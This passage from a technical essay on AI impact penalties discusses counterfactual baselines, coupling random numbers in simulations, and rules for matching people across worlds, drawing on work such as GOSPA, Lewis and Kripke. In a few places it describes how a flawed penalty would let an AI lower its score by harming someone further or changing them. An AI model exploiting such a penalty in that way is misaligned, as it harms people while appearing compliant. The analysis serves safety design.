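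Under the stepwise baseline, the actual and counterfactual worlds split only one action ago, so nearly everyone in one has an obvious counterpart in the other. If a designer fixes the list of people at the branch point, each action also brings a new list, so a child born last year is included.

The drawback is that, as in the red-light example, harm the AI has already set in motion becomes part of the baseline. Suppose the AI has opened a gas tap, and Chi will die within the hour. At the next step, Chi's counterpart in the baseline dies too, so the match is perfect and the loss is 0.

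The inaction rollouts that make the stepwise baseline sensitive to delayed effects also let the two versions of each person diverge again. Twenty simulated years after the branch point, the two Anas have lived separate lives for twenty years, however recently the AI last acted. Turner and colleagues compare the rollouts at a single later moment, so they miss anything that happens after it. Krakovna and colleagues take a discounted average over the whole rollout, which gives the most weight to the early steps, when people have diverged least. However, their quick way of computing it assumes that the environment contains no randomness, so they had no stepwise results for one of their own test environments, where that assumption fails.

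A rollout also needs a rule for what the AI does after the branch point. Lindner and colleagues point out that if the AI does nothing, an agent that jumps cannot plan its landing. For a surgical AI, the rollout would contain the first cut but not the rest of the operation. The patient would die in the actual rollout and live in the baseline, although no one intends to abandon the operation. Lindner and colleagues suggest letting the AI follow its current policy instead, which would remove this spurious death.

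### Why one random seed is not enough

Even if the AI makes no difference, two random rollouts can end with different people alive. Krakovna and colleagues consider a human who may walk into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere in those cases, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90%. They conclude that measuring the agent's effects requires a specific counterfactual, in which the human either does or does not knock over the vase, rather than an average of the two. To get this counterfactual, they propose fixing the environment's random seed.

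A seed is the starting number for a pseudorandom generator, a program that produces a fixed list of numbers that look random. Each time the simulation needs a chance outcome, it takes the next number on the list. Two runs with the same seed use the same list. Modelers have long reused seeds to make comparisons less noisy, a technique called *common random numbers*.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain why reusing the seed usually fails in agent-based models, which simulate each individual in a population. Their examples come from epidemics. Suppose a modeler adds a vaccine that has no effect. The program draws one extra random number per recipient to check whether the vaccine worked. It never does, so the runs with and without the vaccine should be identical. But each extra draw shifts all later draws one place along the sequence of random numbers,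 so from then on people get different incubation periods, contacts and recoveries.

A real vaccine can shift the list by removing a draw. In the paper's example, the program draws a number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease, draws an incubation time only if they do, and then moves on to person 2. The figures below are added for illustration. Each person has a risk of 0.4 and catches the disease if the number drawn is below that risk. The vaccine cuts person 1's risk to 0.12.

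| Random number | Run without the vaccine | Run with the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | Person 1 falls ill | Person 1 stays well |
| 0.15 | Sets person 1's incubation time | Person 2 falls ill |
| 0.80 | Person 2 stays well | Not used |

Vaccinating person 1 seems to have made person 2 ill, even though nothing about person 2 has changed. An impact penalty would count this illness against the AI that gave the vaccine. The only error is in how individuals are paired across the two runs. Each run is a valid simulation on its own, and averages over many seeds are correct.

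Text generation has the same problem. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that reusing a seed isn't enough when two inputs contain different numbers of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) instead has two models share one random variable for each token they generate.

### Giving each event its own number

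An older repair is to keep separate lists for separate kinds of event, such as births and infections. An extra infection then leaves the births alone, but it still shifts all later infections. Buffalo and colleagues want a stronger property, which they call *execution invariance*: any event that occurs in both runs must get the same random number in both, regardless of what happened before it. In symbols,

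U_e = g(seed, event id)

where U_e is the random number for event e, g is a fixed function, and the event id is a label that doesn't depend on the course of the run.

To achieve this, they replace the list with a generator that computes each number from the seed and a label. Person 2's infection might have the label ("infection", 2), and the program gets the same number for it whether or not person 1 fell ill. If person 1 stays well, the program never looks up ("incubation", 1), and the other numbers stay the same. With U_e fixed, lowering someone's risk can prevent their infection but never cause it, since a number that was above the old risk is also above the new one.

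People's own decisions need labels too. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) models a decision process with several agents, in which every state and every agent's action has its own random term. If Ana chooses between two equally good cafés on a whim, she should choose the same one in both worlds unless something has given her a reason to choose differently.

Choosing the labels takes judgment. Buffalo and colleagues describe a patient who sees an infectious nurse in one run and, at the same hour, an equally infectious colleague in the other. The patient has the same luck in both runs if the label names the appointment, but different luck if it names the pair of people, in which case the two outcomes are no longer a valid comparison for that patient. Labeling by appointment is reasonable if the model already includes everything about the nurses that affects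 the risk. Buffalo and colleagues stress that no program can make this choice for the modeler, and compare it to the philosophical debate over what makes something in another possible world the same thing as something in ours.

They recommend labels specific enough to separate distinct events, because without the date, the same number would be used for a person's infection risk every day of their life. Labels should also leave out anything the intervention can change, such as the number of cases that day. The program must not number people in order of birth, because one extra birth would renumber everyone born later. Instead, it gives the initial population fixed numbers and derives each child's identifier from the parent's identifier and the child's place among that parent's children.

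Some people still have no match, even with event labels. If a vaccine saves someone in one run and they later have children, those children don't exist in the run where the parent died. The labels do keep these births from changing anyone else's random draws.

The paper supports these claims with argument and a toy example, without experiments. Its only performance figures come from a 2011 benchmark, in which one suitable generator was about 5% faster than a standard one and another was about half as fast as the standard one. These figures exclude the time needed to compute labels. The paper also suggests a useful check, which is to run a placebo action that changes only the number of draws. If the placebo changes anyone's outcome, the coupling is broken, though passing the check doesn't prove that the coupling works.

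### Slots, and what coupling gains

Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) had already built a working system using a different method, described in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*. Their simulation framework, Starsim, keeps a separate stream of random numbers for every kind of decision and moves each stream to a new fixed position at every time step. It then draws a row of numbers, and each person takes the number at their own place in the row, called a *slot*. If the people in slots 0, 5 and 21 fall ill, Starsim draws 22 numbers to determine how they fare and discards the 19 it doesn't need, so that nobody's number depends on who else is ill.

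The initial N people have slots 0 to N − 1. The two runs may have had different numbers of births, so a newborn can't just take the next free slot. Instead, the program uses the parent's slot to pick a random whole number between N and qN as the child's slot, where q is typically between 2 and 10. If the same parent gives birth at the same time step in both runs, the child gets the same slot in both, although this doesn't settle whether it is the same person. A child born one step later would generally get a different slot. In Buffalo and colleagues' scheme, a parent's first child has the same identifier regardless of when it is born.

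Two newborns can draw the same slot by chance. If they are born at the same step, they start with identical traits, and afterwards they have the same luck in any decision they both face. A larger q makes this rarer but requires more draws.

Events that involve two people need a random number that depends on both, so Klein and colleagues combine the two people's own random numbers. Adding the two and keeping the fractional part was biased toward networks in which nobody infected anybody, so they scramble the digits more thoroughly. Choosing partners by shuffling a list breaks the coupling, because one extra person changes every pair. Their most flexible replacement pairs people who are close in traits such as age, so an extra person mostly changes the partners of people similar to them. Its running time grows with the cube of the number of people looking for a partner.

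They compared coupled runs with runs that only shared a seed, in three simulations. The first followed 100,000 people from 2015 to 2030, with and without a package that prevents 60% of deaths from bleeding after childbirth. They ran each scenario with 250 seeds. When the package reached 10% of mothers, coupling gave the same precision with 38 times fewer runs for maternal deaths and 14,000 times fewer for births. At 90% coverage, it needed 3 times fewer runs for maternal deaths and 1,800 times fewer for births. The package reduced maternal deaths in every coupled pair of runs, but some pairs that only shared a seed showed more deaths with the package than without it.

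In the second simulation, a disease spread through a fixed network of 10 to 10,000 people. Coupling cut the number of runs needed more than tenfold when 5% of people were vaccinated, but only by about 20% when 90% were, because an effect that large is easy to see without coupling.

The third simulation is the most relevant to the choice of branch point. It compared stopping a male circumcision program for HIV prevention in 2020 with continuing it until 2025, in a population with births, deaths and changing relationships. The table shows by what factor coupling reduced the number of runs needed.

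| Years after the worlds part | For infections averted | For deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24 | 95 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| 50 | 1.4 | 1.6 |

After fifty years the program had affected most people in the simulation, directly or indirectly, and perfectly aligned random numbers made little difference. A few coupled runs even had more infections with the program than without it, through real chains of cause and effect. Coupling removes accidental differences between two worlds but can't keep them similar, so it helps much less when the branch point is distant than when it is recent.

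All these figures concern the precision of population totals. Klein and colleagues did not measure anyone's options or score individual matches. An existing simulation may also need extensive rebuilding before it can use their method.

### Compare averages, or compare run by run?

In these epidemic studies, poor coupling only wastes computing time, because the average difference is still accurate with enough runs. With a truncated penalty, poor coupling can cause an error that more runs don't remove. Suppose a person survives the year with probability 0.5 in both worlds, so the AI makes no difference, and let their options be 1 if they are alive and 0 if they are dead.

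If the two runs are independent, there are four equally likely results: the person lives in both, dies in both, lives only in the actual world, or lives only in the baseline. Only the last is a loss, and its size is 1, so the average penalty is 0.25. More runs don't help, because truncation discards the lucky cases that would have canceled the unlucky ones. A thousand such people, each with a weight of 1, would produce a penalty of 250 for an AI that has done nothing to them. If the runs are coupled, the same random number decides the person's fate in both worlds, and the penalty is 0. Comparing expected values also gives 0, since max(0.5 − 0.5, 0) = 0. (The designer must average both worlds. Comparing single actual runs with an averaged baseline gives 0.25 again.)

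Coupled runs and expected values don't always agree. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 0.8. But treatment 1 never kills anyone who would have lived without it, while treatment 2 does so with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Richens and colleagues define harm as exactly this kind of truncated loss, calculated within each possible course of events and then averaged. Applied to the two treatments and to the AI that makes no difference, the three methods give these penalties:

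| Case | Independent runs | Coupled runs | Expected values |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes no difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Comparing independent runs can't distinguish the treatments, and it penalizes the harmless one. Comparing expected values can't distinguish them either, because benefits offset harms. Richens and colleagues prove that the change in a person's expected outcome equals expected benefit (B) minus expected harm (H). The run-by-run penalty is H, while the penalty on expected values is max(H − B, 0). For treatment 2, H is 0.1 and B is 0.4, so the penalty on expected values is 0 despite the harm. Comparing expected values lets Ana's gain in one possible future cancel her loss in another, much as an anonymous measure lets Ben's gain cancel Ana's loss.

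The two penalties are equal whenever H or B is 0. A designer can therefore compare expectations if the action can only hurt a given person or only help them, as when closing a bus route raises everyone's risk on the road. Expectations are also much easier to calculate, because they require no coupling. Attainable utility already compares expectations in random environments, since each of its Q-values is an average over chance.

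The designer has to match people run by run if the penalty is meant to count harms like those of treatment 2, or if chance decides who exists. Suppose Ben splits in two in some runs and not in others. There is then no single list of people to average over, so the designer has to match people within each run before averaging.

Some statisticians object to run-by-run harm. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call it "dangerously misguided" to base treatment decisions on outcomes that nobody can observe. *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) adds that when the outcome is death, a policy chosen this way will in general let more people die. For example, suppose an improved treatment 2 cures 85% and kills 15%, so that H is 0.075. If the doctor subtracts H from the survival rate, treatment 2 scores 0.775 and treatment 1 scores 0.8, so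 the doctor picks treatment 1 and five more patients in every hundred die than under treatment 2.

*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) defends the run-by-run approach with an example in which a treatment helps on average but harms five of the ten people who would receive it. Reducing harm can also require giving up little benefit. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, Richens and colleagues found a dose that reduced harm by 90% but average benefit by only 2%.

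The objection is strongest when the person at risk is the one the AI is trying to help. Before treatment, nobody knows which patients it will kill, and almost any patient would choose the 85% chance of survival. A designer might reasonably use expected values for patients and keep the run-by-run penalty for bystanders, who have not accepted the risk. Calculating both is a good idea in either case because, with proper coupling, the difference between them is the harm that expected values offset against benefits to the same person.

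### When nobody knows the random numbers

In a simulation, the designer knows every random number and can reuse it. Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside simulated environments. If Ana has actually died, someone has to infer what the same chance events would have done to her in the counterfactual world.

Data from the two worlds separately can't determine this. In the example with a survival rate of 0.5 in both, the true average loss could be anywhere from 0, if the same people survive in both worlds, to 0.5, if those who survive in one die in the other. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper bound when the coupling is unknown, which guarantees that the AI never causes more harm than the designer allows for a given benefit. But this can be extremely strict, because an action with no effect on anyone's survival could receive a penalty of 0.5 per person.

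Narrower answers require assumptions. The common *Gumbel-max* model gives each outcome its own random number, adds it to the logarithm of the outcome's probability, and selects the outcome with the highest total. The analyst infers which random numbers fit the observed history and reuses them in the counterfactual. But *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that many other models fit the same data. If the analyst allows all of them, the bounds on a probability are often as wide as 0 to 1, and the uncertainty compounds with each step. Triantafyllou and colleagues obtain a single answer by assuming that outcomes can be ordered so that a larger random number always pushes the outcome in the same direction. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) calculates bounds when the outcome probabilities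 are themselves uncertain.

A distant branch point makes the inference harder. Kazemi, Lally and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes*, show that as a counterfactual path moves away from the observed one, the observations may stop influencing it. The counterfactual is then no better than a fresh simulation. For an AI that has run for ten years with a full inaction baseline, this could bring back the false penalty of 0.25. A designer who needs run-by-run losses can avoid much of this problem by calculating the penalty before the AI acts, when both futures are still simulations and can share their random numbers.

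## Choose a rule for who corresponds to whom

Even when two rollouts share their random numbers, the designer has to decide which person in one corresponds to Ana in the other. People who were alive at the branch point can be matched in three ways. A *label rule* matches people who carry the same index in both worlds, such as a row number in the simulation or an identity number in a public register. A *descent rule* follows a person from the branch point along an unbroken causal line into each world and matches the two people at the ends of the lines. A *similarity rule* matches each person with whoever in the other world is most like them, regardless of their causal history.

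These rules nearly always agree, but they can pick three different people. Suppose that a year after the branch point, the Ana of the baseline is teaching at the town's school and has options of 0.8. In the actual world, an accident has left Ana badly injured and living with relatives elsewhere. Eva, a newcomer of the same age, has taken over Ana's job and flat, and a database error has given Ana's identity number to Ben. (The figures are only illustrative.)

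| Rule | Ana's counterpart in the actual world | Counterpart's options | Loss counted for Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Ben, who has Ana's number | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Descent | Ana, injured | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Similarity | Eva, who has Ana's job and flat | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the descent rule finds the injured Ana. It also requires the most from the world model, the software that predicts what happens in each rollout.

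### Labels and lines of descent

The label rule needs a model that stores each person as a separate entry and keeps that entry for the whole run. Agent-based simulations already do this, and the coupling methods of Buffalo and colleagues and of Klein and colleagues depend on it. Matching is then a lookup, so the designer has no weights to choose and nobody can have two counterparts.

However, an index follows a person only if the programmer made it do so. If the program frees Chi's row when Chi dies and puts a newborn in it, the newborn becomes Chi's counterpart. If Ben splits in two, the program has to give Ben's index to one of the successors arbitrarily. Some world models have no rows. A neural network that predicts video frames produces pictures of people, and a separate tracking program has to label them. Trackers can confuse two people who cross paths, and from then on each carries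 the other's label. *GOSPA and T-GOSPA quasi-metrics for evaluation of multi-object tracking algorithms* (García-Fernández, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents a score for tracking programs that penalizes every such *track switch*.

The descent rule needs a model that produces enough intermediate steps to follow each person from the branch point onwards. A model that predicts only the outcome ten years from now isn't enough. The designer also has to decide whether the body, the brain, or memories and character must continue for someone to count as the same person. In an ordinary life these all continue together, so the decision makes no difference.

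Matching people by continuity from the branch point still works when their names, jobs, looks or opinions change, and someone who takes over Ana's life does not become her counterpart. The matches are also consistent across more than two worlds. If three rollouts each contain one person who continues the Ana of the branch point, all three are counterparts of one another, which helps a designer compare several possible actions. If someone dies or splits, the line of continuity ends or forks, so the designer can see that they need to decide how to handle the case.

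### Similarity as a theory of what might have been

The similarity rule needs only a description of the people in each world. Philosophers have worked out its logic in detail, starting with David Lewis's *Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic* (1968). Lewis wanted to explain what makes it true that someone might have lived differently. In his theory, nobody exists in more than one possible world. Ana might have been a doctor because some other world contains a doctor who resembles Ana closely, and more closely than anyone else in that world does. That doctor is Ana's counterpart. Lewis means overall resemblance, which combines likenesses and differences in many respects and gives more weight to the important ones.

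Lewis used examples to show that the counterpart relation is much looser than identity. It need not be symmetric. Suppose someone in another world is a blend of you and your brother, but much more like your brother. That person is your counterpart if nobody else there is as much like you, but you are not theirs, because your brother resembles them more. The relation also need not be one-to-one. If another world contains twins who resemble you equally well, both are your counterparts. It need not be transitive, because your counterpart's counterpart may be quite unlike you. If nobody in a world is much like you, you have no counterpart there.

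In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke objected that a counterpart's fate is not one's own. His example is Hubert Humphrey, who lost the 1968 US presidential election and cares that he might have won. According to Lewis, "he might have won" means that someone else, who resembles Humphrey, wins in another world, and Kripke thought Humphrey probably "could not care less" about that. The same objection applies to an impact penalty. If the person with options of 0.8 in the baseline is merely someone like Ana, it isn't obvious that Ana has lost anything.

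Kripke instead takes identity across worlds as basic. He writes that possible worlds are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful telescopes". We start with Richard Nixon, whom we can already identify, and ask what would have happened to him if he had lost the election. We don't have to search another world for someone who resembles him, because the question was about Nixon from the start.

Sider (2006), in *Beyond the Humphrey Objection*, answers three versions of the objection. The first is that only the counterpart can win, so Humphrey himself can't. Sider replies that having the possibility of winning *is* having a counterpart who wins, and Humphrey himself has one. The second is that Humphrey cares about possibly winning but not about having a winning counterpart, so these must be two different properties. The third is that they are just obviously different. Sider answers the last two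 by pointing out that people can care about a thing under one description and not under another, if it isn't obvious that both descriptions fit the same thing. For example, someone who never studied chemistry might want water but not care about H₂O.

These replies work as a defense of what "might have" means, but they don't help a designer choose which resemblance to use. In the *Postscripts to "Counterpart Theory and Quantified Modal Logic"* (1983), Lewis granted that the relation is "not very settled at all". It leaves open which respects count, how much each weighs, how much resemblance is enough, and whether an adequate candidate drops out when a better one is available. Context settles these questions differently from one conversation to the next. That may be acceptable in conversation, but a penalty has to be computed the same way every time. In *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating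 Counterpart Relations*, Meacham similarly asks for a context-independent relation in ethics, because otherwise the permissibility of an act could depend on who is discussing it.

Kripke's view fits a simulation with labels well, because the designer writes the branch point, declares that a certain entry is Ana, and asks what happens to her. It fits a learned model less well. A designer who has ten years of predicted video sees unidentified people, one of whom may be Ana. Kripke leaves room for such cases. If we know what would have happened to a table's molecules, we can sensibly ask whether a certain group of them would still be that table, although sometimes there may be no definite answer. To answer such a question, we have to follow the parts forward, as the descent rule does.

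Lewis can accept the descent rule too. The *Postscripts* describe a common kind of counterpart relation that gives decisive weight to a perfect match of origins. We need this relation to make sense of the thought that Hitler might have led a blameless life while somebody else did everything Hitler actually did, because a comparison of careers would wrongly select that other person as Hitler's counterpart. So a designer can use descent without first settling the dispute between Lewis and Kripke.

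### Turning resemblance into an assignment

When a model provides neither labels nor a usable history, a program has to match people by their features. It needs four settings, which answer the four questions Lewis left open: the list of features, their weights, a cut-off for how much resemblance is enough, and a rule for competing candidates. The program uses the features and weights to calculate a distance between each person in one world and each person in the other, where 0 means perfect resemblance. The table of these distances is called a *cost matrix*. Here is one for a baseline with three people, A, B and C, and an actual world with two, X and Y.

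| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The obvious method is to match each person in the baseline to the nearest person in the actual world. A is matched to X, and B and C are both matched to Y, so everyone has a counterpart even though one of the three must be missing. Starting from the actual world instead matches X to A and Y to B, and leaves C without a match. The results differ because C's nearest match is Y but Y's nearest match is B, as in Lewis's example of the brothers. Lewis's theory also allows two people to share a counterpart, but here that would hide a death.

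An *optimal assignment* avoids this by allowing each person at most one partner and choosing the set of pairs with the lowest total cost. The version with a cut-off comes from object tracking, where researchers compare the objects a tracker reports with the objects that were really there. This is borrowed mathematics, which nobody designed for people in simulated worlds. Rahmathullah, García-Fernández and Svensson (2016), in *Generalized optimal sub-pattern assignment metric*, introduced the measure, GOSPA for short. For m people in the baseline and n in the actual world, it is

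GOSPA = [ min over M of ( Σ d(i, j)ᵖ + (cᵖ/2) · (m + n − 2k) ) ]^(1/p)

where M is a set of pairs that uses each person at most once, the sum Σ runs over the pairs (i, j) in M, d(i, j) is the distance between i and j, and k is the number of pairs. This leaves m + n − 2k people unmatched, each at a cost of cᵖ/2. The exponent p is at least 1, and higher values make large distances count for more.

The constant c is the cut-off. Pairing two people costs d(i, j)ᵖ, while leaving both unmatched costs cᵖ/2 twice, or cᵖ. The optimal assignment therefore never pairs people who are further apart than c. With p = 1 and c = 1, each unmatched person costs 0.5, and the main possibilities are these:

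| Pairs | Unmatched | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A–X and B–Y | C | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8 |
| A–X and C–Y | B | 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| C–X and B–Y | A | 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 1.2 |
| A–X | B, C and Y | 0.1 + 1.5 = 1.6 |
| None | All five | 2.5 |

The best matching leaves C unmatched and totals 0.8, but leaving B unmatched instead brings the total only to 0.9. The other ways of making two pairs total between 1.4 and 1.8. An error of 0.1 in the distances would change who counts as dead, so a program should always report both the best matching and the runner-up.

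The cut-off matters just as much. With c = 0.15, A and X still match, but Y is too far from both B and C to match either. The program then reports two people missing and one stranger present, instead of one person missing and one slightly changed. A replacement can pass for the person it replaced if the cut-off is too loose, while people who have merely changed count as gone if it is too tight.

Rahmathullah and colleagues set the penalty for each unpaired person at half of cᵖ to correct a flaw in an older measure, OSPA, which pairs everyone in the smaller group, however bad the match. Suppose the baseline contains two people, and in the actual world one has a close match, at distance Δ, and the other has died. With p = 1, OSPA gives (Δ + c)/2, and it gives the same figure if a complete stranger has also arrived. GOSPA gives Δ + c/2 without the stranger and Δ + c with the stranger. Under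 GOSPA, a stranger's arrival therefore can't make a death look smaller, whereas it did when SafeLife's distance measure was applied to people.

OSPA has another odd property: news about one object can change whether the best estimate includes an unrelated one. *Spooky effect in optimal OSPA estimation and how GOSPA solves it* (García-Fernández and Svensson, 2019) gives an example with two possible objects, one in Madrid and one in Liverpool. Each exists with probability 0.4, independently of the other, and the estimate that minimizes the expected squared OSPA error includes both. If new data raises the probability for Liverpool to 0.9, the best estimate drops the object in Madrid, and if the data lowers it to 0.3, the best estimate drops both. Under GOSPA, the best estimate includes each object whenever its own probability is above 0.5. A designer who is unsure who is alive needs each person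 to be judged separately like this, because news from Liverpool shouldn't change whether someone in Madrid counts as missing.

In the original GOSPA, missing and extra objects cost the same. The 2025 paper by García-Fernández, Gu and colleagues allows different prices, because a self-driving car, for example, must above all not miss anything. An extra object costs ρcᵖ and a missing one (1 − ρ)cᵖ, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. They prove that ρ has no effect on who is paired with whom. The reason is easy to see from the total for unmatched people:

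cᵖ · [(1 − ρ)(m − k) + ρ(n − k)] = cᵖ · [(1 − ρ)m + ρn − k]

On the right-hand side, ρ multiplies only m and n, the sizes of the two populations, which are the same for every assignment. If a missing person is nine times as bad as an extra one, then ρ = 0.1. The penalty for C's absence becomes 0.9, which raises the total from 0.8 to 1.2 and the runner-up's total from 0.9 to 1.3. The pairs stay the same, but only because the two penalties always add up to cᵖ. If a designer raised the penalty for a missing person to 0.9 and left the penalty for an extra person at 0.5, the effective cut-off would rise from 1 to 1.4, and worse matches would become acceptable.

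A designer can therefore decide who corresponds to whom first, and decide afterwards how bad it is for someone to be missing. GOSPA's total should not be the impact penalty, because it measures how much people differ, not what they can do. The penalty uses only the list of pairs and unmatched people from GOSPA. Publishing the parts of the total separately is still useful, and tracking researchers already do this. *Learning Latent Fields in Multiobject Tracking* (2026), for instance, reports errors in location, missed objects and false objects in separate columns for radar and underwater data.

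The calculation is fast because assignment problems of this kind can be solved in polynomial time. But it scores each match separately, so it can separate people who belong together. In an example from Lewis's *Postscripts*, Dee and Dum are twin brothers, and another world has two duplicate planets, each with its own pair of twins just like them. If the brothers are matched one at a time, Dee may be matched to a man on one planet and Dum to a man on the other, so that their counterparts are strangers. Lewis recommends looking for counterparts of the brothers as a pair instead. A parent and child can be separated in the same way if a simulation contains several similar families. If Ana's options include living with her child, separating them makes the comparison wrong, even though each match looks fine by itself.

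### Do not match people on what you are about to compare

A similarity rule works only as well as the features it compares, and including people's options among them defeats the purpose of the penalty. The program will then tend to pair people whose options are equal, which hides the loss the penalty is meant to measure.

In the extreme case, the program chooses the one-to-one matching with the smallest total loss. If both worlds have the same number of people, it can do this by pairing the best-off person in one with the best-off in the other, the second best-off with the second best-off, and so on. The resulting measure is anonymous, even though it appears to compare individuals, so it gives 0 when Ana and Ben swap places.

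The cut-off can make this worse. Suppose the distance between two people is the difference in their options, the cut-off c is 0.5, and the penalty excludes unmatched people. If Ana's options fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the distance is 0.4, so the program matches her with herself and the penalty is 0.4. If they fall to 0.2 instead, the distance is 0.6, which exceeds the cut-off, so Ana has no counterpart and the penalty is 0. An AI that had begun to harm Ana could therefore lower its penalty by harming her more.

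Statisticians have a firm rule against the equivalent mistake when they compare people who received a treatment with similar people who did not. Stuart (2010), in *Matching Methods for Causal Inference*, reviews ways to choose the pairs and divides a study into a design stage, in which researchers form the matches from background information, and an analysis stage, in which they look at the outcomes. Outcomes must play no part in the matching, even when they are already available, because this prevents anyone from selecting the matches that give a desired result. The parallel with rollouts is imperfect, because statisticians match different people in one world, who stand in for a counterfactual that nobody can observe, but matching on outcomes carries the same danger in both cases.

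Stuart adds that researchers should not match on any variable that the treatment may have affected. For an impact penalty, this rules out far more than options. The AI's actions can change people's health, income, address, job and friends, most of which also help determine their options. Ana's job and flat led to her match with Eva. Only features already fixed at the branch point, such as date of birth, fingerprints and genome, are safe to match on.

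Once the designer has removed everything else, similarity adds little as an independent rule. A person alive at the branch point has exactly the same earlier history in both worlds, so matching people by that history gives the same pairs as descent. Fingerprints and genomes are useful because they are traces of the shared past that a person still carries years later. They are evidence of who someone is, but that doesn't mean they are what makes someone that person. Kripke likewise insists that the properties we use to identify an object need not be essential to it.

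Meacham's paper contains the published rule closest to what an impact penalty needs. Meacham wrote the rule for an ethical theory that compares how well off people would be under each available choice. It has four conditions. The matching must be one-to-one. Anyone alive before the choice must be matched to someone with exactly the same history up to that moment. As many people as possible must have counterparts. If several matchings remain, the rule selects one that minimizes the harm attributed to the option under assessment.

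That last condition matches people by their welfare, and it can hide harm as Stuart warns. In one of Meacham's cases, two populations come into existence after the choice, and the rule pairs people who are equally well off, so neither option harms anyone. Meacham considers this an advantage because the theory is supposed to treat the two options as equally good. Meacham also suggests that adding matching conditions before the last one might identify people more plausibly. For people alive at the branch point, the condition on shared history determines nearly all the matches, and the last condition matters only for people whose histories are exactly alike. A designer can keep the first two conditions for them and drop the fourth.

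One of Meacham's tests for a matching rule is whether it gives plausible verdicts when combined with the right moral theory. A designer can legitimately apply this test before choosing a rule, by trying several on invented cases and rejecting those with absurd results. The error Stuart describes is letting the rule use people's options in the case being judged.

### When the match is partial

Sometimes the program cannot determine who is who. In the worked example, B–Y was only 0.1 better than C–Y. Suppose B's options are 0.9 and C's are 0.3 in the baseline, Y's are 0.6, and a missing person loses everything. If Y is B, then B and C each lose 0.3, for a total loss of 0.6. If Y is C, then B loses 0.9 and C gains, for a total loss of 0.9. A designer who thinks there is a 70% chance that Y is B can take the weighted average, 0.7 · 0.6 + 0.3 · 0.9 = 0.69. The average must be taken over complete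 assignments, because Y can't be B in one part of the calculation and C in another.

In other cases, everyone knows the facts and the match is still a matter of degree. A severe brain injury may leave Chi's body alive with few of Chi's memories and little of the old character. A designer could then replace the yes-or-no match with a degree s between 0 and 1 and calculate the loss as

s · max(V_b − V_a, 0) + (1 − s) · L

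where V_b is Chi's options in the baseline, V_a is the injured person's options, and L is the charge for someone with no counterpart at all.

Let V_b = 0.5, V_a = 0.1, s = 0.3 and L = 0.5. A full match gives a loss of 0.4, while the graded formula gives 0.12 + 0.35 = 0.47, which reflects the view that part of Chi is gone. Without the L term, the loss would be only 0.12, and the injury would reduce the penalty by making the victim less like Chi. A rule that grades matches therefore has to include a penalty for the unmatched remainder.

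Even with that term, grading has a serious flaw. Suppose an AI tutor helps Chi through university. Chi's options rise to 0.7, but Chi's opinions, friends and ambitions change so much that s is 0.6. Chi loses no options, but the formula still gives 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.2, so the AI would get a lower penalty by keeping Chi as Chi was. A descent rule sets s = 1 in both cases, giving a loss of 0.4 for the injury and 0 for the degree, which is better for a penalty on lost options. It misses whatever is bad about losing one's memories beyond the loss of options. A designer who cares about that should penalize it explicitly as a harm to Chi, instead of treating the injured person as less than fully Chi.

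For people alive at the branch point, descent should be the standard, and labels are the practical way to apply it. At the branch point, the designer gives each person an index and stores with it a few features that are already fixed. At the end of each rollout, the program checks that the person carrying the index still has those features. Ben's fingerprints would show that he isn't Ana, and a search for Ana's would find her in the other town. If the model keeps no entries for people, the program can run the optimal assignment on the stored features alone. Some models predict only coarse facts about a distant future, such as who holds which job, without histories or lasting features. They can support an anonymous measure, but the designer shouldn't use them to decide what happened to Ana.

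## Decide how to treat people conceived after the worlds part

The descent rule covers everyone alive or in the womb at the branch point, but not a child conceived a year later. Designers can't ignore this gap, because the children born from later conceptions are not mostly the same in both worlds, even when the AI has done something quite minor.

### Why the two worlds soon contain different children

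Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of *Reasons and Persons*, starts from the fact that each of us grew from one particular egg and one of millions of sperm. If a couple conceives a few seconds earlier or later, a different sperm almost certainly fertilizes the egg. Because it is disputed whether the resulting child would still be the same person, Parfit makes the safer claim that you would never have existed if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, since the egg would then have been different too. Some philosophers think a person could in principle have grown from other cells, but Parfit argues that they can also accept this claim, because it is only about what would in fact have happened.

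In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019) show that tiny changes in timing can alter who is conceived. Anything that affects traffic slightly speeds up or slows down many people's journeys, and some of those people will conceive a child that day. A difference of a few milliseconds is likely to change which of about 200 million sperm reaches the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen grant that a single drive to the supermarket may not change any conception, but say the risk is significant. An AI that reroutes a bus line changes many journeys every day, so it will almost certainly change who is born in the town.

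The children who are born go on to delay, meet and marry other people, so the difference spreads. Parfit thinks that after one or two centuries, the community would plausibly contain nobody who would have been born either way.

### What strict identity does to the penalty

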